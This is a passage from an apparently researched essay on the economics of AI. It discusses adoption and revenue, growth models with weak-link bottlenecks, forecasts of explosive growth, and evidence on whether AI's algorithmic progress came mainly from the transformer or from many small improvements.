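Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year if sales continued at their recent rate, so it can overstate income if growth slows. The jump in OpenAI's figure from August to September is particularly uncertain because the two reports may have counted different things. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the company's revenue and usage grew at an annual rate of about 80-fold in early 2026, when it had planned for 10-fold. At an 80-fold annual rate, they would roughly triple in three months.

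These figures are the best evidence against slow adoption, even allowing for large errors. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that researchers should measure how intensively people use AI as well as how many have tried it. Spending reflects intensity better than the Census count does, because a firm that runs agents all day pays far more than one whose staff occasionally use a chatbot. A small number of heavy users could therefore explain why revenue has grown so much faster than the number of firms using AI.

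The latest figures for the two companies total about $135 billion a year, or little more than 0.1% of world output. Spending can also come before benefits, as it did when factory owners bought motors to turn their old shafts. Customers have started paying for AI very quickly, but the revenue doesn't yet show that they have changed how they work.

Developers also keep less than their revenue, because they pay for staff, chips and electricity. Suppose AI developers together made $30 billion a year beyond a normal return on their investment. If this were 7% of the value their products created, as in Nordhaus's estimate, the total would be about $430 billion and everybody else would get about $400 billion. If it were 30%, everybody else would get only $70 billion. Nobody has measured the total well enough to choose between these percentages, so the split between developers and users remains unknown.

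### Chips, data centres and platforms

Broad adoption does not guarantee broad gains. A bakery, a bank and a hospital may all use AI and still depend on the same few suppliers. Nordhaus's estimate allows for this, because the 98% that innovators do not keep goes to other producers as well as consumers. The journalist Derek Thompson points out that Narayanan and Kapoor count winner-take-all markets and powerful monopolies among the normal results of a new technology.

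The largest of these other producers is currently Nvidia, which sells chips. It took in $89 billion from data centres in the three months to 26 July 2026, Fortune reported in *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026). At that rate, it would take in about $356 billion a year, more than twice the reported annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The data centres also belong to a small group of companies. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's count after their first-quarter results.

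Companies recover the money they spend on data centres only when customers pay to use them. If they build too many, prices will fall, and users will gain at the owners' expense. Electricity also shows that benefits can be widely shared even when a few companies control supply. In the years around the First World War, large central power stations replaced many factories' own generators, and holding companies took control of whole regional networks. But state governments regulated what the power companies charged, and David and Wright note that the real price of electricity fell substantially. No regulator sets the price of AI, so customers have to rely on competition to keep it down.

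Slow adoption might even help the largest companies. A firm that already sells office software or runs a popular search engine can add AI to a product people use every day, while a start-up with a better model has to win customers one at a time. If adoption is slow because people stick with products they know and trust, the companies that make those products can collect much of the gain, no matter who made the discovery.

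The view is weakest on military power. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves secret capabilities and raises different questions. A government could use AI for cyberattacks without waiting for banks and hospitals to reorganise, although armies are themselves large organisations that often change slowly.

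## What growth models say about large and small innovations

Even after firms adopt a new technology, its effect on the economy depends on how ideas build on one another and on what else production needs. Economists study both with growth models, equations that relate a country's output to its workers, machines and knowledge. These models show why some forecasts put annual growth with powerful AI near 2% and others above 30%, though they can't predict the next AI advance.

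### The idea production function

Many models of long-run growth contain an idea production function, an equation for the rate of new discoveries:

dA/dt = c × L^λ × A^φ.

A is the stock of ideas, measured by how productive it makes the economy, and dA/dt is how fast that stock grows. L is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and c is a constant that sets the scale. If the exponent λ (lambda) is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries. If it is below 1, they make fewer than that because some duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ (phi) measures how old ideas affect new ones. If it is above zero, old ideas make new ones easier to find, as the microscope did in biology. If it is below zero, new ideas get harder to find as the stock grows, because people have already found the easy ones.

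Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of ideas, g:

g = c × L^λ × A^(φ − 1).

When φ is below 1, the exponent on A is negative, so growth slows as ideas accumulate unless research effort rises. If L grows at a rate n, then L^λ grows at λn, while A^(φ − 1) shrinks at (1 − φ)g. Growth is steady when the two cancel out, which happens at

g = λn/(1 − φ).

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) sets λ at 1 and φ at −2, following earlier estimates for the United States. With those values, research effort has to grow by 3% a year for ideas to grow by 1% a year. The economy's returns to research, r, equal λ/(1 − φ), which is one third here, so doubling all the research ever done raises productivity by about 26%.

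The equation implies that a large insight mostly brings forward progress that would have come anyway. Suppose one insight doubles A overnight while research effort keeps growing by 3% a year. Growth in A immediately drops from 1% a year to an eighth of that, because the remaining ideas are now much harder to find. After fifty years, A is 37% higher than it would have been without the insight, and after a hundred years it is only 11% higher.

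This result assumes that the insight came from the supply of ideas researchers were already working through. An insight that made all later research easier would raise c instead, and its benefit would last. Yudkowsky's insights into general thinking would be of this kind, so the equation isn't evidence against his view.

### The same average, different paths

An AI method that becomes three times as efficient every year improves 81-fold in four years. So does a method that stays the same for almost four years and then improves 81-fold at once.

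| Years since the start | Steady 3x a year | One 81x advance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 3^0 = 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 |
| 3 | 27 | 1 |
| 4 | 81 | 81 |

Both paths have the same average growth rate, but they yield different amounts of work. If a firm uses the same amount of computing power each year, at the efficiency available when the year begins, the steady path gives it 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 units of work over the four years. The other path gives it 4. It would have given 324 if the large advance had come at the beginning.

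The paths also differ for a laggard that is always one year behind. On the steady path, it always has a third of the leader's efficiency. On the other path, it is level with the leader for three years out of four, then has 1/81 of the leader's efficiency for a year. The same one-year lag can therefore be harmless or disastrous, depending on when the laggard needs to respond.

National growth figures hide these differences. An economy uses thousands of technologies, and if their jumps come at different times, total output rises smoothly. Steady growth in rich countries is therefore weak evidence that individual advances are small. It is even weaker evidence about AI, because AI is one technology and any jumps in its progress aren't averaged out this way.

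### How much better the next idea is

Samuel Kortum (1997) described research as a series of random draws. Each draw is an idea of some quality, and the economy uses the best idea found so far. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) shows that after K draws, the chance that the next idea sets a new record is about 1/K, whatever the distribution of quality. The distribution determines how much better the new record is than the old one.

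Kortum's model needs a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an idea's quality exceeds x is x^(−β). Very good ideas are then rare, but not extremely rare. Progress is lumpier when β is low. If β is 2, each new record is on average twice as good as the last, and one in a hundred is more than ten times as good. If β is 5, the average improvement is 25%, and only one record in 100,000 is more than ten times as good as the last.

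Many familiar distributions have thinner tails than the Pareto. In an exponential distribution, a new record exceeds the old one by the same absolute amount on average, so the percentage gain shrinks as the record rises. Suppose researchers have tried a million ideas and better tools let them try ten million. The best idea typically becomes about 3.2 times as good under a Pareto distribution with β at 2, but only about 17% better under an exponential distribution.

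Sustaining growth with thin tails requires an enormous number of new ideas, and Jones showed that combining ingredients can supply them. He treats each idea as a recipe that can include or leave out each of N ingredients, so there are 2^N possible recipes. Twenty ingredients give about a million recipes, and forty give about a trillion. With an exponential distribution, the best recipe improves in proportion to N, so productivity grows by 2% a year if the number of ingredients researchers have explored grows by 2% a year.

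Both accounts produce steady growth, but they predict different numbers of valuable ideas. In Kortum's model, the yearly number stays constant even as the number of researchers grows, because the ideas are large, whereas in Jones's version the ideas are small, so the number has to keep rising. Jones reports that yearly counts of patents, breakthrough patents and academic papers have all risen substantially. He also cites Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas, who found that half of nineteenth-century US patents combined existing technologies in new ways, compared with over three-quarters of recent ones.

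This somewhat supports Hanson's belief that most progress comes from small contributions. But firms also file more patents when the law rewards it, and academics publish more when their careers depend on it. The counts cover all fields together, so large innovations could be relatively more common in AI than in the rest of the economy.

### Improvements to existing products

*How Destructive is Innovation?* (Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow, 2019) uses data on jobs from US census records of all private businesses outside farming from 1983 to 2013 to estimate where productivity growth came from. A firm can contribute by improving its own product, taking over a rival's market with a better version ("creative destruction"), or introducing something entirely new.

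They concluded that most growth came from improvements to existing products, and that firms improving their own products contributed more than creative destruction did. If growth had come mainly from creative destruction, with newcomers regularly taking over whole markets, more firms would have suddenly gained or lost a large part of their workforce than actually did.

They also concluded that most growth came from established firms, because firms less than five years old employed a modest share of workers. That finding is less secure, because Klenow and Li (2020), in *Innovative Growth Accounting*, tracked workplaces as they opened, grew and closed over almost the same period and found that firms up to five years old produced almost half of growth. Large established firms produced only a tenth, though they employed a quarter of workers. Klenow and Li still agreed that most growth came from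 firms improving their own products.

The estimates are weaker evidence about the size of ideas than they seem. If Google uses the transformer to improve its translation service, the method counts a major new architecture as an established firm's improvement to its own product. A large invention in one industry can also appear as thousands of small improvements in the industries that use it.

Job growth is a poor measure of innovation in AI in particular, because a software company can serve ten times as many customers without hiring ten times as many people. In services and shops, which make up most of the data, Garcia-Macia and colleagues suggest that innovation may take the form of new or better establishments, such as another Walmart store, which has little in common with inventing an AI model. The research is better evidence about competition, since it suggests that newcomers with better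 products do not usually displace established firms.

### When a large innovation first lowers output

The economists Elhanan Helpman and Manuel Trajtenberg showed in the 1990s how a general-purpose technology could make an economy poorer before making it richer. In their model, each new technology is useless until firms have developed enough components for it. Output falls during this period because some people leave production to work on the components, while everyone else continues with the old technology. The delay resembles the one before electric motors raised factory productivity, except for the fall in output. Once there are enough components, firms switch to the new technology and output rises quickly. Helpman and Trajtenberg called the two phases "a time to sow" and "a time to reap".

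Suppose 100 workers each produce one unit a year with the old technology. A new technology would let each produce 1.5 units, but only after 50 worker-years of development. If ten people spend five years developing it, output falls from 100 to 90 for those five years and then jumps to 150. The economy loses 50 units in total and recovers them in the first year after the switch.

If another technology of this kind arrives every 20 years, output rises by half in each cycle, or about 2% a year on average. Technologies that raised output by 22% every ten years would give the same average. But if each changeover still took 50 worker-years, the economy would use twice as much labour on changeovers. Many small advances could therefore take more labour to adopt than a few large ones, if each requires its own reorganisation. Small improvements that work with existing components don't require this reorganisation,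 which is one reason firms can adopt them quickly.

Actual growth has been smoother than growth in the model. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports that average US income has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, through electrification, the combustion engine, semiconductors and the internet. These technologies overlapped, so one could have been raising incomes while firms were still preparing for another. Charles Jones, whose work the post summarises, says growth might have slowed without them. If so, AI might be what keeps growth at 2%.

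### A limit set by the remaining tasks

Computing power is the clearest example of an enormous advance with a modest effect on growth. Jones notes that a desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. He explains the difference with "weak links", tasks that limit output because other tasks can't replace them.

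The size of the limit depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. An elasticity of 0.5 means that when one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, people use only about 0.5% more of it relative to the other. Suppose AI makes a share s of tasks x times as productive, with the same workers and machines staying on each task. If tasks started out equally important and the elasticity is 0.5, output compared with its starting level is

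1/(s/x + 1 − s).

If AI makes half of all tasks 10 times as productive, output rises to 1.82 times its original level. At 100 times, it rises to 1.98 times. However productive those tasks become, output can never more than double, just as someone who covers half the distance of a journey instantly still needs the usual time for the other half.

The example also shows who gains. At the start, half of all spending goes to the tasks AI will improve. Under perfect competition, that share falls to about 9% when AI makes them 10 times as productive and to 1% when it makes them 100 times as productive. The rest pays for the people and machines that do the remaining tasks. This result depends on rivals having AI that is nearly as good, because a single company that controlled the AI could charge much more than a competitive price and keep part of the saving.

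Jones and Tonetti give a formula for the largest possible gain at any elasticity below 1. If AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of costs, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)), where σ (sigma) is the elasticity. The formula gives these upper limits:

| Share of costs that AI makes free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (about the share of software) | 1.01x | 1.02x | 1.06x |
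| One third (a rough figure for office and other cognitive work) | 1.19x | 1.5x | 3.4x |
| Half | 1.35x | 2x | 8x |
| 95% | 3.6x | 20x | 8,000x |

Unlimited free software would therefore raise output by about 2% or less, unless tasks are fairly easy to substitute for each other. The elasticity matters a great deal once AI does most of the work. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. They cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for substitution between capital and labour, while *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites a range of 0.45 to 0.87. Neither measure need equal the elasticity between tasks, because firms can also switch a task from workers to machines.

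The table treats software as a fixed set of tasks. If better software also let AI do accounting, design and medical work, the share in the first column would rise, and the 2% limit would no longer apply.

### Reaching more tasks

Suppose the elasticity is 0.5 and AI is already 10 times as productive as before at half of all tasks. Making it 100 times as productive at those tasks raises output by another 9%. Extending the original tenfold improvement to 90% of tasks instead raises output by 189%, to 5.3 times its level before AI improved. An advance that makes AI useful for more kinds of work can therefore raise total output far more than one that makes it much better at work it already does.

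The last tasks that AI takes over raise growth the most. Suppose AI takes over one percentage point of tasks each year and makes each of them 100 times as productive. Output grows by 1% in the first year, by about 50% in the 99th and by about 99% in the 100th. Steady progress in AI would produce a sudden jump in economic growth at the end, because the final steps remove the last bottlenecks.

In a 2017 model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, machines take over tasks at a pace set outside the model, and their productivity at each task stays fixed. As Jones and Tonetti summarise it, bottlenecks can hold growth back, but growth can explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu write that the model allows almost complete automation with limited growth, because the tasks that improve slowly make up a growing share of the economy.

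In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines improve and automation speeds up as ideas accumulate. They first estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they used for the old ones, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. The estimate relies on a measurement they call "heroic", because they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to judge when each task had become automated. The result is still consistent with the arithmetic above, in which moving into new tasks matters more than improving at old ones.

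They then simulated the future. In one simulation, automation continues much as it has across American business since 1950. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. The March 2026 draft gives these results:

| | Continuing past patterns | Every industry like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in income per person in 2040 | little above 2% | nearly 10% |
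| What happens by 2060 | income 13% above its old trend | income becomes infinite, unless some tasks always need people |

The equations no longer describe a real economy once income becomes infinite, but the path towards that point is informative. In a simplified calculation that omits the full effect of weak links, income explodes 23 years after the simulation starts in 2020. With the full effect included, it takes about 40 years. Growth in that simulation also builds up gradually, so it would probably pass Christiano's test, which requires a four-year doubling before a one-year doubling. These figures are provisional, and by May 2026 the slides for a talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), had a fast case in which growth reached 13%.

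In the simulations, who gains depends heavily on whether the last few tasks are automated. If AI and robots eventually do everything, all income goes to the owners of machines. If 3% of tasks always need people, the machine owners' share eventually falls towards zero, because their products become almost free. In the slower simulation, these two outcomes are nearly impossible to tell apart for 75 years. The simulations don't show whether one company or millions of investors would own the machines.

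Research also has weak links. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models idea production as many research tasks that depend on one another. AI's effect on the pace of discovery depends on the share of tasks it can do, how productive it is at them and how severe the bottlenecks are. If machines account for 20% of a laboratory's spending, a small improvement that makes them 10% more productive speeds up progress by about 2%. But a drug company with an extremely capable AI may still have to wait for the results of trials in patients.

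### The case for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as a year in which world output rises to at least 30% above its previous peak. Their main argument combines the idea production function with people's ability to build AI workers. The human workforce grows slowly however rich a country becomes, but a country with AI that can replace workers could spend its extra output on more AI.

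Suppose such an economy doubles its AI workers, its machines and its research. Doubling the workers and machines doubles output. With returns to research of 0.32, the figure Erdil and Besiroglu take from estimates for the United States, doubling research also raises productivity by about 25%, so output rises about 2.5-fold in total. The economy can reinvest the extra output, so each doubling tends to come sooner than the last.

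This argument allows for ideas getting harder to find. Growth accelerates as long as doubling the workers and machines raises output by more than about 60%, because the gain from research makes up the difference. If an input that people can't easily increase, such as land, keeps the increase in output below that level, growth doesn't accelerate in this way.

Their next argument is that growth could become explosive without any new ideas. They estimated that, at 2023 prices, the hardware to run an AI equal to one worker might cost about $15,000. If so, an economy that reinvested 20% of its output could build AI workers fast enough to grow by 30% a year. The estimate depends on how much computation the human brain performs, which is very uncertain. If the brain performs ten times as much as their preferred figure, they thought explosive growth was unlikely at 2023 prices, though hardware keeps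 getting cheaper.

Erdil and Besiroglu also considered a one-off gain from partial automation. If AI does 90% of tasks almost for free and the elasticity is 0.5, output rises 100-fold in their calculation, compared with only 10-fold under the earlier formula. Their figure is higher because they assume all the workers and machines from the automated tasks move to the remaining 10%, which then have ten times as many inputs. That assumption seems too generous for the near future, because an accountant can't quickly become an electrician and a data centre can't become a hospital. Over several decades, with retraining and new investment, the true gain could be anywhere between 10-fold and 100-fold.

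Even a 100-fold gain leads to growth of 30% a year only if it happens within about 18 years. If people still have to do 25% of tasks and the elasticity is one third, the gain is 8-fold even if workers and machines can move freely, and it would have to happen within about eight years for the same growth rate. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that a case like this could block explosive growth, for instance if companies can't trust AI to make important decisions without supervision.

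### Why many economists expect less

Economists who doubt explosive growth often cite the historical record. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* points out that no past technology pushed growth above 3%, and argues that we would need strong evidence to expect something hugely different from AI. For the next ten years, Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and Aghion and Bunel's reply, which put the figure at 0.7.

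The record is good evidence about technologies that left people with plenty of essential work, but much weaker evidence about a technology that could do all of it. Hanson's growth modes also show that growth has changed a great deal over longer periods. Charles Jones writes in his slides that growth could explode, "but slowly!", and he expects AI to change the world between 2015 and 2045 much more than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

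Other inputs could also become bottlenecks. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and that built-up land could expand nearly a hundredfold. These figures show that growth could continue for a long time before reaching a physical limit, but not how quickly anyone could build the power stations, get permission to use the land or persuade neighbours to accept it. Erdil and Besiroglu also point out that China has sustained growth of about 10% a year, but explosive growth would require three times that rate across the whole world. After considering nine objections, they estimate about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century.

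Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of Jones's model but disagrees about how soon robots can replace human labour. It predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, because robots should be able to do general physical work about as well as people by around 2030. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for at least several decades, such as rewiring an old building or caring overnight for a confused patient with dementia. If robots can do the work that matters most for production, human labour stops being the main weak link and the elasticity between human and automated tasks hardly matters.

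The disagreement is therefore largely about how soon machines will do the last essential tasks, many of which are physical. Rapid progress in software and mathematics is weak evidence about this. The blog's author assumes that AI's fast gains on computer-based tasks will carry over to physical ones, and cites early work on robot dexterity in support. Robots that could work in unfamiliar homes and building sites, at a lower cost than people and without constant help, would be much stronger evidence for explosive growth than another large improvement at writing code.

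## Whether past AI progress came from a few large advances

Researchers can test whether AI's past progress came from large or small innovations by taking a modern model, undoing its improvements and measuring how much more compute it then needs to perform as well. Gundlach and colleagues did this for language models to explain a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

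Ho's team estimated the total improvement by comparing hundreds of past models, but the comparison didn't show which advances produced it. The total could have come from either a hundred improvements of about 10.5% each or two of about 150-fold each.

### Undoing improvements one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues started with a small transformer of 3.6 million parameters. In each test, or ablation, they replaced one modern component with an older one and compared the compute the two versions needed to predict unseen text equally well.

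| Improvement | What the component does | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | shapes each unit's response to its inputs | 1.17x |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding | represents the order of the words | 1.44x |
| Pre-RMSNorm instead of post-RMSNorm | keeps the numbers inside the model in a workable range | 1.87x |
| AdamW instead of SGD | adjusts the parameters during training | 1.67x |
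| Newer learning-rate schedules | set how large those adjustments are | less than 1.05x |

None of these changes doubled efficiency, and together they improved it less than the separate results implied. The individual gains from four components multiplied to 3.55x, but when the team reversed all four at once, the loss was only 1.33x. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might do worse than it did in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Reversing one component can exaggerate its importance in the same way, so multiplying the gains claimed in separate papers makes small improvements look larger than they were.

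The leading language models before the transformer were long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), a kind of recurrent network. At this small scale, the modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues then included published estimates for three improvements they had not tested: using only part of a model for each word (2x), better data (up to 3x) and better ways of splitting text into pieces (about 1.6x). That brought the total to 76x, which left a factor of about 290 to explain.

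### An advantage that grows with compute

The missing factor could come from scale-dependent improvements, which help more as training runs get bigger. To look for them, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with 1.6 to 29 million. They measured each model's loss, its average error in predicting the next piece of text. Text is partly unpredictable, so they subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the loss that no model could avoid. The rest fell as training compute C rose:

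avoidable loss = A × C^(−α).

A is a constant, and α (alpha) measures how much extra compute helps. α was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for transformers. Halving the avoidable loss therefore takes 2^(1/0.067), or about 31,000, times as much compute for an LSTM and about 1,700 times as much for a transformer. Each halving makes the transformer's advantage about 18 times larger. Within the experiments, the advantage rose from 7.9x at an avoidable loss of 3.4 to 29x at 2.5.

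Transformers with older components had an α of 0.089, almost as high as that of modern ones. The later components somewhat reduced the compute needed for training at every size, but they hardly changed how much a model improved with more compute.

The other scale-dependent improvement was a better balance between model size and training data. Kaplan and colleagues recommended in 2020 that developers with more compute should spend most of it on a larger model. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, a developer following the first rule would make the model 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much data, while one following the second would increase both by a factor of about 3.2. Gundlach and colleagues used published formulas to calculate how much extra compute the older rule requires, but did not train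 models to test the result. They also assumed that developers switched from the first rule to the second, which is uncertain for many models.

They then extended these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, their figure for a notable training run in 2023, and got a total gain of 3,360x. Because the separate gains multiply, the natural way to divide the credit is in proportion to their logarithms. If two improvements of 10x combine to give 100x, each gets half the credit.

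| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to the transformer | 352x | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7x | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6x | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360x | 100% |

By this accounting, one architecture, the transformer, provided most of the gain, and correcting a mistaken rule provided more than all the remaining changes together. This supports Yudkowsky's belief that a single design can matter more than a long list of refinements, but not his expectation that the discoverer would pull far ahead, because Google published the transformer and competitors built on it.

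The gain also grew over time, as developers trained larger models. At the compute levels of 2017, it was about 77x. For someone training with only 10¹⁶ FLOPs, algorithms would have improved about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would give in ten years. The same published ideas were therefore far more useful to projects with a lot of compute.

Even 77x may overstate the transformer's contribution. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, reported figures that imply it used at least five or six times less training compute than the best earlier single translation models. Those models were a tougher comparison than a plain LSTM because some already used attention, which had been introduced about three years earlier. Part of the gain from LSTMs to transformers therefore came from attention, not from the transformer itself.

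### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The largest transformer in these experiments needed roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. The 2023 run used about 65,000 times as much, so a small error in α leads to a large error in the estimated total. If the difference between the two values of α were 25% larger or smaller, the total could range from 485x to 35,860x, even with the curves still matching the experiments at 10¹⁶ FLOPs. The transformer and the rebalancing remain the largest part of the total throughout that range, so the finding that two changes dominate is more reliable than the figure of 3,360x.

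Commenting on the first version of the paper for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, Ho described a larger gain of over 20,000x, for a larger training run of 10²³ FLOPs. He called the extrapolation across five orders of magnitude heroic. The paper's current total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000x it was meant to explain. Better data, better ways of splitting text and many untested small improvements could all contribute to the difference.

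The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs, because researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers well, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling up LSTMs. They acknowledge that a more thorough search for good training settings could narrow the gap or even change the trend. Similarly, researchers long thought SGD was much worse than Adam for training transformers, until a 2025 study found that the right settings nearly closed the gap.

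Small improvements may have contributed more than their 12% share suggests. Some of them, including certain kinds of normalisation, save little compute but make training more stable. A change that stops a huge training run from failing can show no gain in a small run that would have succeeded anyway. If developers needed dozens of such changes before they could train transformers at the 2023 scale, the transformer could not have produced its 352x gain alone.

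### Better data since 2019

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data and left it out of their total. They now cite a September 2026 experiment as a sign that newer datasets could have a larger effect. The two researchers who ran it chose one published model recipe (an architecture and its training procedure) and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models with different combinations of recipe and text, using 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOPs for each, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks made up mostly of multiple-choice questions.

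At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text gave a 12.0x gain. Replacing the 2019 recipe (OpenAI's GPT-2) with the 2025 recipe (the open model OLMo-2) gave 3.7x. On a log scale, data therefore accounts for about two thirds of the gain. As with the ablations, the combined gain was smaller than the separate gains imply. They multiply to 44x, but the measured joint gain was 1.57x a year, which compounds to about 15x over six years.

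The 2019 collection, OpenWebText, had only about 9 billion words and word fragments, taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection, UltraFineWeb, drew on copies of much of the internet, and its makers trained a separate program to recognise the pages most likely to improve a model. Such collections improve through many choices about what to copy, clean and discard, which fits Hanson's picture of progress better than a new architecture does.

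These results are compatible with Gundlach and colleagues' findings. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so an experiment that starts in 2019 can't measure the gain from inventing the transformer. Both studies found modest gains from later changes to the model. Together, they suggest that one large architectural advance came first, and that better data then mattered more than better designs, at least for small models.

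The figure for data could be quite different for the largest models. A small model can't absorb much, so it benefits a lot from careful selection, whereas a large one may learn more from a bigger and rougher collection. The figure also depends on the choice of test. A diverse collection called the Pile did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because scientific papers, computer code and patents don't help much with everyday multiple-choice questions. The study also excluded text written by other AI models and text bought from human experts, both of which leading companies use.

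### Estimates for all of software

Estimates based on released models are much higher than the 1.57x a year in this experiment. In Ho's review of them, published by Epoch AI, the central estimates for training on general text run from about 3x to 20x a year, with error bars from about 1.1x to 300x. Ho's own best guess is 10x a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2x and 50x. His guess includes post-training, the further training that turns a general text predictor into a useful assistant. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* has a higher estimate still, based on the least compute that any model has needed to reach each level of ability.

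Ho is suspicious of these figures, including his own. At 10x a year, training would have become about a million times as efficient in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model released in December 2024. DeepSeek-V3's design has several improvements, but he doubts they could explain such a large gain. He thinks better data and a few scale-dependent algorithms explain much of it, although he isn't sure the numbers add up.

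One way to get better data is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's performance with about 3% of the compute. Researchers usually count only the compute spent on the smaller model, so distillation can make methods look far more efficient than they would be for someone who also had to train the larger one.

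Ho also accepts a serious criticism of the 22,000x estimate. His team assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. If the laboratories with the most compute also had the best methods, the calculation can confuse the effect of compute with the effect of methods. Parker Whitfill argued that the true rate of progress could be as much as nine times slower. Gundlach and colleagues may therefore have been trying to explain too large a total, in which case the unexplained 6.5x might not exist.

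### Reasoning models

In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which came from a new training procedure rather than a new architecture. Developers train an existing language model on worked solutions and then use reinforcement learning to reward reasoning that leads to good answers.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, which Ho wrote with Arden Berg in 2025, estimates how much this helped. They plotted how the scores of OpenAI's non-reasoning models rose with training compute, then used that trend to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, its reasoning counterpart. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much. Across several models and tests, the estimates ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central figure of about 10x.

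A 10x gain from a single change is large compared with the ablation results, which were all below 2x. Ho and Berg thought it was plausibly larger than the transformer's gain on these benchmarks. That comparison depends on scale, because the transformer's gain was 7.9x in the smallest experiments and 352x in the extrapolation to 2023.

Some of the computation saved in training is used instead when the model answers. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as much text when it reasoned at length, so each answer needed much more computation. Ho and Berg estimated that reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally to the gain. Competition mathematics improved enormously, but about a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, including one that tests whether a model can identify where a photograph was taken.

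Reasoning models are still a second large advance within ten years, and Hanson said that two in a row would be better evidence of lumpiness than one. But other companies released similar models within months, so OpenAI was not the only company with a reasoning model for long. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, about a month after the full version of o1.

### A speed record made of small changes

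The clearest case of progress through many small steps is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance in the shortest time. 21 changes had made training 15 times as fast by early 2025. If every change had contributed equally, each would have made training about 14% faster. The changes involved almost every part of the system, including the optimiser, the attention mechanism and the code that runs on the chips.

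The contest shows that many small improvements can add up quickly when competitors share their methods and can test an idea in minutes. It can't show how such improvements compare with a new architecture, because competitors began with a transformer and the task stayed small. A design that became useful only with a thousand times more compute would have lost. The record also measures time, so it counts gains from code that runs the same number of calculations faster.

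*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* says that many optimisations suit a particular model size or type of hardware, a point that applies to the speed record. Engineers have to keep optimising because hardware and models keep changing, but the gains for any one setup are limited. A company can therefore make hundreds of small improvements over several years without them adding up to one very large gain.

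### What researchers cite and study

In 2018, Hanson proposed using citations to test whether AI progress depends unusually heavily on a few large advances. If it does, a few AI papers should be far more important than the rest, and citations should be more concentrated in AI than in other fields. A review in *Science* that year reported that most disciplines have nearly the same citation distribution once each paper's citations are divided by the average for its field and year. Hanson predicted that recent machine learning would look much like the other fields, but he did not report a separate measurement for it.

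The similarity between fields is weaker evidence than it seems. Researchers might cite papers according to their rank instead of their value. Suppose the best idea in one field is twice as valuable as the second best, and in another field a thousand times as valuable. If researchers in both fields cite by rank, the citations will look the same. Hanson raised this possibility and thought it unlikely. Citations also leave out unpublished methods, and companies have good reason to keep valuable discoveries secret.

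*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) tracked the topics of 80,814 papers accepted at five major AI conferences between 2017 and 2025. Some topics stayed marginal for years and then grew very rapidly within one to three years.

| Year | Papers on language models | Papers on diffusion models | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | fewer than 340 | about 128 | 8,733 |
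| 2023 | 944 | about 757 | 12,121 |
| 2025 | 3,720 | about 2,101 | 19,800 |

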